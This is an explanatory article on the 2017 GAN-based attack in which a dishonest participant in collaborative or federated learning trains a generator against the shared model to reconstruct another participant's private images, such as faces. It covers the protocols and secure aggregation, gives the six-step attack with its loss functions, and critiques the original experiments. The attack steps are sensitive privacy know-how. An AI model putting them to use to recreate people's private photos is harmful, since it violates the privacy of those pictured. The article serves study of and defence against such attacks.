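# How a participant in collaborative or federated learning can reconstruct another participant's private images

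## How collaborative training works and what each party sees

In collaborative learning, several parties train one neural network without pooling their data. Each party, called a participant or client, trains on its own images and sends a server only numerical updates to the network's parameters. The server combines these updates and sends back the shared model. Researchers at Google named a version of this for phones "federated learning", and the term now covers the whole family of methods.

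The law often forbids hospitals to share patient records, but a model trained only on one clinic's patients may do badly elsewhere because those patients are too alike. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015) gave this as a reason for its collaborative training protocol, which lets each participant keep its images on site. Keeping them there does not guarantee that they stay private. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that a dishonest participant could train an image generator against the shared model and produce pictures resembling a class that only another participant had examples of, such as one person's face. The attack depends on what the parties send each other and who can see it.

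### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a network that takes an image and returns one number per class. These class scores are usually positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities, such as 0.9 for Alice and 0.06 for Bob. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are mostly the weights on the connections between its artificial neurons. Even the two small networks that Shokri and Shmatikov used to read handwritten digits had 105,506 and 140,106 parameters.

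Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient, and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

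$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is one parameter, $E$ is the loss on the batch, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training images. Since the gradient depends on the images in the batch, sharing it can reveal information about them.

### The 2015 protocol: participants take turns and the server adds

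In Shokri and Shmatikov's protocol, the participants first agree on a network design and what it should learn, including the list of classes. The server keeps a global copy of the parameters. Each participant then repeats four steps.

1. Download a fraction of the server's parameters, favouring those with the most (and most recent) changes, and overwrite the local copies with them.
2. Train for one epoch on the local images.
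3. Subtract the old parameters from the new ones. The difference is the participant's update. (Shokri and Shmatikov call it a gradient, stretching the word from one batch to a whole epoch.)
4. Select a small fraction of the update, either the largest values or a random sample of those above a threshold, cap their size, and upload them.

Before uploading, participants can also add random noise to get differential privacy, a formal limit on what the uploaded values reveal about any one training example. The server simply adds each uploaded value to its own copy of that parameter.

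The participants can train in a fixed order, in a random order, or all at once without coordinating. The fixed order gave the best accuracy, nearly that of training on the pooled data. In these tests each participant had 600 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Shokri and Shmatikov report that a participant working alone got 93.16 per cent accuracy. Collaboration raised this to 98.71 per cent when participants shared 1 per cent of their parameters and 99.14 per cent when they shared 10 per cent. Pooling all the data gave 99.17 per cent.

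The paper's privacy argument is mainly about uploads: participants never upload images, and the few values they do upload should reveal little about any single image. But in most of the experiments participants downloaded all of the parameters, so each of them regularly held a complete and current copy of the shared model.

### Federated averaging: the server averages

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind, which meant huge numbers of participants with slow connections and very unequal amounts of data. Their protocol, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random set of participants and sends all of them the current model. Each one trains on its own data, possibly for several epochs, and sends back the resulting parameters. The server then takes a weighted average:

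$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of participants in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across $S_t$. (The published pseudocode sums over all participants, but only the selected ones send back a model.) If a round has two participants, one with 600 images and the other with 200, their models have weights of three quarters and one quarter in the average.

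The weights add up to one, so the same rule also works in terms of changes. Write $\Delta_k$ for the difference between what participant $k$ sends back and what it received:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \, \Delta_k$$

Steering the shared model is much harder under federated averaging than under Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 protocol. In the 2015 protocol, the server adds an upload at full strength, and with a fixed order the next participant starts from a model that contains all of it. In federated averaging, the server first multiplies each upload by $n_k/n$, which is one tenth for each of ten participants with equal data. For a phone system, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, suggest 10,000 participants per round out of 10 million, so a single phone would rarely take part and would hardly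 change the model when it did.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 100 participants, ten of them active in each round. When everyone had a random mix of digits, a convolutional network (the standard type for images) reached 99 per cent accuracy in 20 rounds, compared with 626 when participants computed one gradient per round. They also tried a deliberately difficult split in which most participants had only two of the ten digits. Reaching the same accuracy then took 229 rounds, compared with 483 using one gradient per round. This split matters more for privacy because a participant who had only 3s and 7s ends up with a model that recognises every digit.

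In another experiment, they trained two networks on separate small sets of digits and averaged the parameters. The averaged network performed badly if the two had started from different random values, but it beat both of them on the full training set if they had started from the same values. Federated averaging relies on this common start, so the server sends the same model to everyone it selects. A designer can't just stop giving participants the model, because the method depends on it.

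### What secure aggregation hides, and from whom

A server that sees each participant's update separately can learn a good deal from it. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such networks usually have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and its gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. The server could therefore tell which words someone had recently typed by checking which gradients are non-zero.

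But the server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation uses cryptography to give it only that. Suppose two participants have the numbers 5 and 7. They privately agree on a random number, say 40, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The first participant sends 5 + 40 = 45. The second sends 7 − 40 = −33, which wraps around to 67. Either number alone looks random. The server adds them to get 112, then drops the hundred to get 12, the correct sum. In the actual protocol, every pair of participants agrees on a random number like this, called a mask, for every entry of the update. One adds it and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the total.

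Phones lose their connections, though, and a missing phone leaves masks that no longer cancel. So each participant splits its masking secrets into shares and distributes them, encrypted, among the others. If someone drops out, enough of the remaining participants can combine their shares to rebuild the missing masks. But a server could falsely report that somebody had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask that person's update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second mask. The remaining participants will release shares for one of a person's two masks, but never both. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the users, and with 1,024 users and about a million parameters it multiplies the traffic by 1.73.

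Bonawitz and colleagues analyse three threat models, all of which treat the server as the potential attacker and assume that every participant follows the protocol. They also require that participants learn nothing from the aggregation itself. But the server then uses the sum of the participants' updates to make a new model and sends it to the next set of participants.

| Party | Updates it can see | Shared model |
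|---|---|---|
| Server | Every participant's | Yes |
| Server under secure aggregation | Only the sum | Yes |
| Participant, with or without secure aggregation | Only its own | Yes, whenever it takes part |

Hitaj and colleagues made this point about Google's design in 2017, based on an announcement and two papers, without access to the running system. Their attack requires a shared model that has learned its task, and secure aggregation doesn't stop the model from learning. Encrypting the updates has the same limitation. Some encryption schemes let a server add up numbers it cannot read, which hides even more from the server, but the participants still need a readable model to train on.

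A participant can inspect every parameter of the shared model, feed in any image, and read all the class scores, including those for a private class, which is one it has no examples of. It can also compare the model from one round to the next. If there are only two participants and each knows how much data the other has, either can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's update exactly, even with secure aggregation. With thousands of participants, the same subtraction gives only the total for everyone else.

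### Passive and active attackers

A passive attacker follows the protocol and studies whatever it receives. Shokri and Shmatikov assumed a passive attacker because they did not expect participants such as medical institutions to be actively malicious. An active attacker also manipulates what it trains on or what it sends. Hitaj and colleagues assumed an active attacker that looks honest because it takes its turn, uploads the agreed number of values, and adds noise if the rules require it.

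Poisoning means sending manipulated updates, or training on manipulated data, to steer the shared model. With robust aggregation, the server discards or dampens updates that look abnormal. Robust aggregation rules that inspect updates one at a time are hard to combine with secure aggregation, which hides those updates from the server.

### Model inversion

The simplest passive attack on a trained model is model inversion, which searches for an input that the model assigns strongly to a chosen class. According to *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, the first such algorithm targeted a linear regression that predicted doses of a medicine, and recovered genetic markers used as inputs. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to more complex models, including face recognition models, where an attacker who knows only a person's label tries to reconstruct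 their face.

To search for an image that an image classifier assigns to a target class, the attacker starts with any image, even a plain grey one, and computes its score for that class. Back-propagation, which computes the loss's slope for each parameter, can also compute the score's slope for each pixel. The attacker changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score, keeps the parameters fixed, and repeats. *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday, 2019) classes Fredrikson's attack as passive, since it works from the final parameters and doesn't interfere with training, and the attack of Hitaj and colleagues as active.

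A high score doesn't guarantee a sensible picture. Training teaches a classifier to separate the images it is given, but does little to determine how it scores the many pixel patterns that no camera would produce. Hitaj and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks labeled a random-looking image "airplane" and a slightly altered picture of a school bus "ostrich". An attacker who searches through the pixels for a high score can easily end up with an image that scores very well but shows nothing.

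In 2017, Hitaj and colleagues called convolutional networks notoriously difficult to invert, which was fair at the time. *The Secret Revealer*, from 2020, also describes earlier attempts to invert neural networks as unconvincing, even on simple designs, but it reports a high success rate on deep networks using a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images.

### Generative adversarial networks

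The generator in the 2017 attack comes from a method that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it is a real one from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does, until nobody can tell the fake money from the real. In symbols:

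$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is a list of random numbers, and $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from $z$. For any image, $D$ gives the discriminator's probability that the image is real. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over $x$ in the first term and over $z$ in the second.

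The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number. So the first term is highest, close to zero, when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is highest when it gives generated images a probability near 0. The discriminator adjusts its parameters to maximise the sum. The generator appears only in the second term and is trained to push $D(G(z))$ towards 1, which drives that term far below zero. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the name minimax comes from having a maximisation inside a minimisation.

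In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one training step for the discriminator with one for the generator. Early in training, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the second term then has almost no slope for the generator to follow. To fix this, they had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but much steeper slopes at the start.

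As for where the game ends, for a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ say how likely the image $x$ is among real and among generated images. If the two distributions match, this is one half everywhere, and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best exactly at that point, where $V$ equals $-\log 4$, about −1.39. They also proved that training gets there, but only for idealised players that can adjust the distributions directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* is blunt that this second kind of result doesn't carry over to real networks, which adjust parameters. Real training can go wrong, for instance when the generator gets too far ahead of the discriminator and produces nearly the same image whatever the random input.

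In the formula, $x$ appears only in the first term and $G$ only in the second, so the generator is never trained directly on real images. It learns entirely from the slopes that come back through the discriminator. This matters for privacy because a person with no access to the training images can still train a generator if they have a network that did learn from those images. In collaborative learning, the server gives every participant such a network.

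## 2017: how one participant trains an image generator against the shared model

In an ordinary GAN, one person holds the real images and trains both networks. The attack that Hitaj and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in October 2017 splits this work between two participants. The victim trains the shared model on real images, as the protocol requires, without knowing that the attacker is training a generator against it. As far as the three researchers knew, nobody had used a GAN maliciously before.

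### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker is a regular participant that wants to find out what the images in a private class look like. It doesn't control the server and has no connection to the company that runs it. To everyone else, it appears to follow the protocol.

The participants have to agree on the network's architecture and the full list of labels before training starts, so the attacker knows both. But it may not know what a label stands for. Hitaj and colleagues imagine a class of horses labeled "jj3h221f". The attacker could see from the generated images that the class contains animals and not cars or airplanes.

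The attacker also needs white-box access, which means being able to read the model's parameters and compute gradients through the network. Every participant has this access. Someone with black-box access can only submit images and read the results.

Hitaj and colleagues' attacker works during training, watching the model change from one turn to the next and influencing what the victim's training adds to it. Anyone who has the finished model can try model inversion on it, which Hitaj and colleagues don't find surprising.

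In the paper's notation, the victim declares that it has data for labels *a* and *b*, and the attacker declares *b* and *c*. Both have examples of *b*, but only the victim has examples of *a*, the private class. The attacker made up *c*, the fake class, so nobody has real examples of it. In the paper's illustration, *a* is the digit 3 and *b* is the digit 1. The attacker doesn't strictly need the 1s, because it can run the attack without any real data of its own.

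The fake class needs its own output in the shared model. Hitaj and colleagues built networks with 11 outputs for the ten digits and 41 for a collection of 40 people's faces. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, object that this changes the shared model's architecture, which a real participant would not have the power to do.

Whether they are right depends on who writes the list of classes. In Shokri and Shmatikov's protocol the participants agree on the list, and Hitaj and colleagues let each participant declare any number of labels. An attacker could get its extra output just by claiming to have photos of a 41st person. If a company fixes the list in advance, the attacker can't add a class this way but might misuse an existing one. That is closer to how *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes the attack, where the attacker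 makes the model confuse the target class with another class that the attacker knows.

### The attack, turn by turn

The participants first run the protocol normally for several epochs, until the server's model and both local models reach a set accuracy. The victim then takes an ordinary turn, training on its images of *a* and *b*. The attacker's turn has six steps.

1. Download parameters from the server and put them into the local model, like any other participant.
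2. Make a copy of this fresh model to use as the discriminator.
3. Feed random numbers to the generator, run the resulting images through the copy, and adjust the generator so that its images score higher as class *a*.
4. Generate a batch of images and label them *c*.
5. Add them to the real images of *b* and train the local model on the mixture.
6. Upload the agreed fraction of the changes.

The victim then takes its next turn, starting from a model that contains the attacker's changes, and the two alternate until training converges. The attacker does almost the same things as an honest participant. It adds only the copy, the generator and the false labels, all of which stay on its own machine.

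The generator turns 100 random numbers into a small greyscale picture. Its first pictures are noise. It improves only through step 3, where the attacker works out how each pixel affects the score for *a* and then how each of the generator's parameters affects each pixel.

With more participants, the attacker does exactly the same on its turn, while each of the others trains honestly on its own classes.

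### The losses

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_c$ are the raw scores for an image $x$, and $w$ stands for the parameters of the shared model, the probability of class *a* is

$$p_w(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a} + e^{s_b} + e^{s_c}}$$

Hitaj and colleagues describe the generator's task in words. Sariyildiz and colleagues put it more exactly: the generated images should maximise the probability of the target class according to the shared model. As a loss, that is

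$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log p_w(a \mid G(z))\right]$$

This has the same form as the practical version of the generator's objective in an ordinary GAN, which maximises $\log D(G(z))$. It replaces the probability that the image is real with the probability that it belongs to class *a*. The attacker changes only the generator's parameters here, not $w$.

The victim minimises the standard loss for classifiers, called cross-entropy, on its own labelled images:

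$$L_V = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim V}\left[\log p_w(y \mid x)\right], \qquad y \in \{a, b\}$$

This loss is ordinary, and the victim's labels are all correct. But the raw score for the fake class *c* is in the denominator of every probability, so the victim's training also adjusts that score, even though the victim has no images of the class.

In step 5 the attacker minimises the same kind of loss on its own mixture, with weights that depend on how many images of each kind it uses:

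$$L_A = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim b}\left[\log p_w(b \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log p_w(c \mid G(z))\right]$$

The attacker trains the generator to make images that the local model classifies as *a*, then trains the local model to classify those images as *c*.

Adding a class for generated images was not a new idea. Hitaj and colleagues credit it to Goodfellow and colleagues, but the discriminator in that paper gives a single number. A closer match is Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, who added a "generated" class to an ordinary classifier so that it could also learn from unlabelled images. They split the classifier's loss into two parts, and the same split works for the victim's loss on an image of class *a*:

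$$-\log p_w(a \mid x) = -\log\left(1 - p_w(c \mid x)\right) \; - \; \log \frac{p_w(a \mid x)}{p_w(a \mid x) + p_w(b \mid x)}$$

The last term is the loss that the victim would have if *a* and *b* were the only classes. The term before it is a penalty for mistaking a real image for a generated one. If $D(x) = 1 - p_w(c \mid x)$, the probability that the image is not from the fake class, this penalty is $-\log D(x)$. The attacker's loss on its generated images is $-\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The sum of these two losses is the discriminator's objective in an ordinary GAN, negated because it is a loss. The discriminator is trained on real images from the victim and generated images from the attacker.

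The attack differs from an ordinary GAN with an extra class, where the generator succeeds if its images pass for any real class, because the attacker wants one class in particular. There is no proof that this arrangement converges either. Salimans and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand how the generator and the classifier interact, even when a single owner controls both. They found that people judged the generated images to be better when the discriminator also had to sort real images into classes. They attribute this to sorting making the network concentrate on the features that people use to recognise things. If they are right, a classifier may be a fairly good discriminator for an attacker to use.

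### Why the fake class makes the victim reveal more

Suppose that *a* is Alice, *b* is Bob, and the victim's phone holds photos of Alice. In Hitaj and colleagues' description, the attacker generates pictures of Alice and falsely labels them as someone called Eve. The victim's training then has to find details that distinguish Alice from Eve, and those details go into the shared model.

*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) shows how the cross-entropy loss changes with each raw score. The slope is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class and the predicted probability for every other class. Training moves each raw score against its slope, so an image of Alice raises Alice's raw score in proportion to $1 - p_w(a \mid x)$ and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

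Suppose the model gives one of the victim's photos of Alice probabilities of 0.5 for Alice, 0.1 for Bob and 0.4 for Eve. If the Eve class is removed and the other raw scores stay the same, 0.5 and 0.1 are each divided by their sum, 0.6, so that the remaining probabilities add up to one.

| Class | Probability with *c* | Correction with *c* | Probability without *c* | Correction without *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
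| *a* (Alice, correct) | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| *b* (Bob) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| *c* (Eve, fake) | 0.4 | −0.4 | – | – |

For the same photo and raw scores, the correction to Alice's score is three times as large with the fake class. Without that class, the model already assigns Alice a fairly high probability, so training on the photo changes the model little. The loss is also lower, at 0.18 compared with 0.69 with the fake class. The difference of 0.51 is exactly the penalty for mistaking a real image for a generated one.

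A larger correction doesn't by itself explain why the model would pick up finer details. Tracing the correction one step back into the network helps explain this. Zhao and colleagues show that the slope for the weights leading into a class's output is the slope for that class's raw score multiplied by the activations of the previous layer, which measure how strongly the network detects various features in the image.

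As an artificial example, suppose the model has only two features, "Alice's face shape" and "glasses". The real photo has activations of 2 and 1. The generator reproduces the face shape but doesn't yet reproduce the glasses, so its picture has activations of 2 and 0. Suppose the model gives this fake a probability of 0.5 for Alice. In units of the learning rate, the weights leading into Alice's output change as follows.

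| Training step | Face shape → Alice | Glasses → Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Victim trains on the real photo, label *a* | +0.5 × 2 = +1.0 | +0.5 × 1 = +0.5 |
| Attacker trains on the fake, label *c* | −0.5 × 2 = −1.0 | −0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 0 | +0.5 |

The face shape cancels out because the real and fake pictures share it, and the glasses remain. The next time the attacker trains its generator, the generator can raise its score for Alice by drawing glasses. The cancellation would never be this clean in practice, because real networks have hundreds of overlapping features and train on many images at once, and the second party starts from a model that the first has already changed. But the example gets the direction of the effect right, and it fits the remark by Hitaj and colleagues that if Alice wears glasses or has brown hair, the attack will leak it.

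The generator's slopes follow the same rule. If the model gives a generated picture 0.3 for Alice, 0.1 for Bob and 0.6 for Eve, the generator's training pushes Alice's raw score up with a strength of 0.7, Eve's down with 0.6 and Bob's down with 0.1. Most of the downward push acts against whatever made the picture look fake to the model.

The fake class also keeps the corrections from shrinking. In normal training, once the model scores a photo of Alice at 0.99, the correction is only 0.01. A good generator keeps the model from reaching that score. If the fakes became indistinguishable from the photos of Alice, and there were equally many of each, the model could do no better than split its probability evenly between *a* and *c*. The correction to Alice's score would then stay at about 0.5 for as long as training continued.

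That would harm the honest participants, since a model that can't tell Alice from Eve is less useful to them. Wang and colleagues list this among the attack's drawbacks, because the mislabelled images that the attacker adds to the training tend to damage the shared model. An attacker who only wants the pictures might not care, but a victim that regularly tested the model on its own photos could notice the damage.

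### Why the generator needs no individual gradients

Hitaj and colleagues compare the process to a police sketch. An artist who never sees the suspect draws a face from an eyewitness's description and corrects it using the eyewitness's feedback. In the attack, the generator corresponds to the artist and the shared model to the eyewitness. The comparison leaves out the fake class. To include it, the artist would have to pass off each sketch as a different person, so that the eyewitness had to look at the suspect again to explain the difference.

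The generator's loss $L_G$ contains only the shared model's parameters and the attacker's own random numbers. The attacker computes all the gradients on its own copy of the model, so it doesn't need the victim's update or even need to know which participant is the victim. Gradient inversion requires much more information. The method of Zhao and colleagues, for instance, works only if the attacker has a separate gradient for each training example.

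This is why Hitaj and colleagues say that the attack depends on the discriminator's accuracy, not on the values of its gradients. The updates can reach the server truncated, summed with others or (they argue) with noise added. If the resulting model still learns to recognise Alice, the generator can still train against it.

Accuracy alone is not quite enough, because a generator trained against a fixed model could produce meaningless images that score highly, a problem that spoils many attempts at model inversion. In the 2017 attack, the model keeps changing. If the generator produces a meaningless pattern that scores 0.95 for Alice, the attacker labels that pattern *c* and trains the model on it. The pattern's score for Alice then falls, and the generator has to produce something else. Hitaj and colleagues similarly describe a GAN as a way to produce more training images and so cover more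 of the space of possible pictures.

The two networks also have to improve at roughly the same pace. In an ordinary GAN the owner can control this and keep the generator from getting so far ahead that it makes nearly the same image every time. Salimans and colleagues explain why that happens: the discriminator looks at each image separately, so nothing in its slopes tells the generator that its images are too much alike. The attacker can't decide how often the shared model gets updated, since the protocol does that, and can only choose how much to train the generator in between. (Then again, an attacker who wants to know what Alice looks like could live with a generator that only ever produces one good picture of her.)

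The opposite problem occurs when the discriminator gets too far ahead of the generator. Sariyildiz and colleagues note that in the 2017 experiments the generator and the classifier both train from scratch, so the gradients that reach the generator early on are useful. To test a generator that starts late, Gilbert trained a GAN for five epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, then kept the discriminator and trained a new generator against it. The new generator produced nothing recognisable. Gilbert concludes that an attacker would have to start in the first round and keep up from then on, and that a server could block the attack by pretraining the model on public data.

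That seems like too much to conclude from this test. Gilbert's discriminator had spent five epochs learning to reject another generator's fakes, and the new generator's images had no effect on it. In the attack Hitaj and colleagues describe, the early epochs are ordinary classifier training, and the attacker's images change the model afterwards. But their two descriptions differ on when the attack begins. In the one for two participants, the attacker waits until the models are accurate, while in the pseudocode for many participants, the attacker generates images from the first epoch.

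### Any participant against any other

Hitaj and colleagues call collaborative learning less desirable than the centralised training it was supposed to replace, because any user can violate the privacy of any other without the company's involvement. They imagine an ordinary user who targets a celebrity or a politician. When everyone uploads their data to one company instead, only that company can violate their privacy.

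Collaborative training increases the number of possible attackers from one company to everyone who takes part. But a participant who attacks gets generated likenesses of a class, whereas the company in the centralised case has the actual photos. Which is worse depends on how much people trust the company compared with thousands of strangers, and on how much a likeness reveals.

The attacker chooses a label, not a person, so the attack does not always single out one participant. If only one participant has photos of Alice, attacking the label "Alice" targets that participant, but if ten have them, the generator learns from the combined effect of all ten. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, point out that the attack assumes one participant holds all the training data for the target class, and they knew of no real deployment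 like that. A malicious server that sees separate updates can more easily single someone out, and Wang and colleagues built their own attack around such a server. They add that the fake class loses most of its influence once the server averages the updates.

Later papers kept the basic design. Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, use the same *a*, *b* and *c* set-up as the threat their defence must stop. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still describes attackers who train a local generator alongside the shared model. But it also presents such attacks as a way to determine whether a specific data point was in a participant's training set, which no step of the 2017 algorithm does. The generator makes new pictures of a class, and Melis and colleagues saw no evidence that a GAN used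 in this way can distinguish a training image from others of the same class.

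## 2017: the experiments on digits and faces

Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of faces. They ran the collaborative tests with Shokri and Shmatikov's code for the 2015 protocol, so the victim behaved as a participant in that system would.

### The data and the networks

The digits came from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, or roughly 6,000 per digit, and 10,000 test images. The faces came from a collection usually called the Olivetti or AT&T faces, which has ten images each of 40 people. According to AT&T Laboratories Cambridge's *The Database of Faces* (2002), the lab took the photos between 1992 and 1994, with everyone upright and facing the camera against a dark, uniform background. Lighting and expression vary for some people, and a few wear glasses in some photos but not others.

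The shared model was a small convolutional network, with 11 outputs for the digits and 41 for the faces, counting the fake class. The layer sizes that Hitaj and colleagues list for the digit model add up to 105,707 parameters, 201 more than the smaller of Shokri and Shmatikov's two networks. The extra parameters are the 200 weights and one constant for the fake class's output, and they make the model about 0.2 per cent bigger.

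The generator was adapted from DCGAN, a published design for convolutional GANs. Faces are harder to generate than digits, so the attacker trained its generator more times per epoch in the face experiments.

### Model inversion against a generator

In the first test, which involved no participants, Hitaj and colleagues trained a convolutional network on all 60,000 digits and then ran Fredrikson's model inversion on it. They computed the gradients exactly instead of approximating them as Fredrikson's version does, which should have helped if it made any difference. They then trained a GAN ten times, once for each digit, until the discriminator's accuracy was above 97 per cent.

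Model inversion worked well on a simpler, fully connected network but produced nothing clear from the convolutional one. The GAN produced recognisable digits.

It's hard to say what made the difference, because the two methods differ in more than one way. Model inversion searched the pixels directly and had access only to the finished network. The generator trained alongside the discriminator, which learned from all the real digits, so the setup was close to an ordinary GAN. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge the difference in timing and say their attack suits collaborative learning because it has access to the network during training. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the generator or the timing mattered more. They could have separated the two by training a new generator against the finished network, or by running model inversion on a series of snapshots from training.

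The poor result for model inversion is also weak evidence about convolutional networks today. According to *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025), reported success rates for recent attacks exceed 90 per cent. These attacks usually search only among the images that a generator can draw, not among all possible patterns of pixels. The 2015 method was bad at extracting information that the networks already contained.

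### Two participants and ten digits

In the first collaborative test, the victim had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The attacker also had the fake class, which it used to go after one of the victim's digits. Hitaj and colleagues ran this with three settings:

- both participants upload and download all the parameters;
- both download everything but upload only 10 per cent in each epoch;
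- both upload and download only 10 per cent.

They printed the generated digits from each setting, with the closest training image from the victim above each one. Sariyildiz and colleagues later cited the results as showing that the attack still works when participants share only a fraction of their parameters.

A participant who uploads 10 per cent of this model still sends more than 10,000 numbers per epoch, over many epochs. Shokri and Shmatikov's model had also learned almost as well at that rate as from pooled data, so there was little reason to expect the attack to work less well.

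### Faces, with two participants and with 41

The two-participant test on faces had the same design. The victim had photos of 20 people, and the attacker had photos of the other 20 plus the fake class. Hitaj and colleagues tried several upload rates and describe the reconstructions as considerably good, though some were noisier. They attribute the noise to the small data set and to low upload rates, which reduced the model's accuracy much more here than with the digits.

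The largest test had 41 participants. Each of the 40 honest ones had the photos of one person. The attacker had no real images and trained the shared model only on pictures it had generated. Everyone uploaded and downloaded all the parameters. Hitaj and colleagues call the results very good, and this test is their best evidence that the attack works with more than two participants and without any data of the attacker's own.

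The 2017 paper doesn't give the accuracy of the shared model in this test, and it may have been low. Sariyildiz and colleagues, who later used the same protocol, found it difficult to train with five or more participants because the server's parameters quickly overfitted to the participants' local data. A participant with ten photos of one person is an extreme case, because it can reduce its loss just by making the model answer "Alice" to every photo. The next participant then trains the model to answer "Bob" instead.

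Under federated averaging with equal weights, the attacker's update would have made up only about 2.4 per cent of the average. Hitaj and colleagues predicted that their attack should be equally effective in this setting, but they did not test the prediction, which later researchers did.

### With and without the fake class

The last comparison is the most informative because it tests the new part of the attack. Hitaj and colleagues ran two versions of the attack on the digits 0 and 3. In the passive version, the attacker trained a generator against the shared model but didn't put the generated images back into training. In the active version, the attacker labelled those images as the fake class and trained on them as usual. The two participants had no digits in common, and training ran until the model's test accuracy exceeded 97 per cent.

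The active version gave much clearer images after only 50 epochs per participant. Wang and colleagues describe the passive version's images as unrecognisable. Hitaj and colleagues add that learning was faster with the fake class, but they don't report how much faster.

This fits the paper's explanation of what the fake class does, but the comparison covers only a few pictures of two digits. GAN training varies from run to run, so without repeated runs we can't tell how often either the passive or the active version fails.

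Hitaj and colleagues also noticed that the generator started to produce good images as soon as the model reached about 80 per cent accuracy. There are several reasons not to treat this figure as a threshold below which everyone is safe.

By the time the model reached 80 per cent accuracy, the generator had also had more training, so the good images could be partly due to the extra steps. A separate test with heavy noise, where the model never learned and the generator failed too, does suggest that accuracy matters. But the 80 per cent figure covers all classes. With ten equally common digits, a model could score 80 per cent without ever recognising a 3, and another could recognise every 3 long before it reached 80. An attacker cares about accuracy on the private class, which Hitaj and colleagues don't report. The faces also don't fit well with any fixed threshold, because Hitaj and colleagues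 were happy with many of them even though they say accuracy tended to stay low on that data set.

### Judging success by eye

Hitaj and colleagues don't report a success rate for any of these tests. They looked at the generated images and printed some of them, without giving a rule for choosing which ones. They call one reconstructed face essentially indistinguishable from the original photo, but they didn't ask anyone who didn't already know the answer to pick the person out of a line-up. With 40 people in the data set, this test would have been easy to run.

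Putting the closest training image above each result makes the match look more impressive than it is. The victim had about 30,000 images of digits, so any decent drawing of a 3 will look a lot like the nearest of several thousand real 3s, whether or not the generator learned anything about that particular image. The attacker also couldn't make this selection, because it doesn't have the victim's images. In *SoK*, a benchmark of reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the related practice of generating too many images and counting those that best fit the private data as the result.

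The distance measure that Hitaj and colleagues used, the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images, can also mislead. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) examined a similar measure on small crops of photos. Shifting a crop by two pixels hardly changed how it looked, but it could change which training image came out as the closest. They concluded that showing the nearest neighbours can detect only the starkest forms of overfitting. In the attack, a slightly shifted copy of a private photo could therefore end up next to the wrong photo, and nobody would notice that it was a copy.

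A better check would have used MNIST's 10,000 test images, which neither participant trained on. If the generated digits were closer to the victim's training images than to an equal number of test images of the same digit, that would be evidence that the generator had learned something about individual training images. If they were equally close to both, the generator had learned only what that digit looks like in general.

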